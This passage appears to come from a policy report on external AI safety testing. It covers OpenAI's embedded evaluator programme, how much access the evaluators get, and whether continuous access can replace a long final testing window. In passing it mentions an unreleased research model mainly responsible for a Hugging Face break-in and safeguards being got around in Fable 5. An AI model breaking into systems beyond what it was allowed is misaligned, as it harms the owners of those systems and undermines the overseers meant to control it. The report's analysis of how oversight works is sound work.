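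Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

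Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes, fairly it seems, that it does not meet Altman's promise.

Anthropic's broader access hasn't made all of the evidence public. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

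### Can continuous access replace a long final window?

The best argument for continuous access is that some dangerous models never have a final testing window. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so even a six-month testing window before each public launch would not have covered it.

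Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testers can't judge these by sending questions to a finished model. METR's estimate of Anthropic's research pace, for example, relied on internal data.

Companies often change a model or its safeguards shortly before release. After the first tests of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Amazon used Mythos Preview for nine weeks, but the safeguards it got around in Fable 5 were new. Evaluators who have followed a model for months still need to test the version users will get, with the safeguards it will have at release.

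Continuous access also requires people to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's September incident is a small example, since the run continued for hours even though the monitoring worked within minutes.

Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December, so there is little evidence yet on how much final testing time such programmes could save. The saving is probably modest. In the earlier example of a 20-day assessment, getting the model's best performance took five days, and evaluators inside the company could do much of that work on earlier checkpoints. They would still need about 15 days with near-final versions for the rest.
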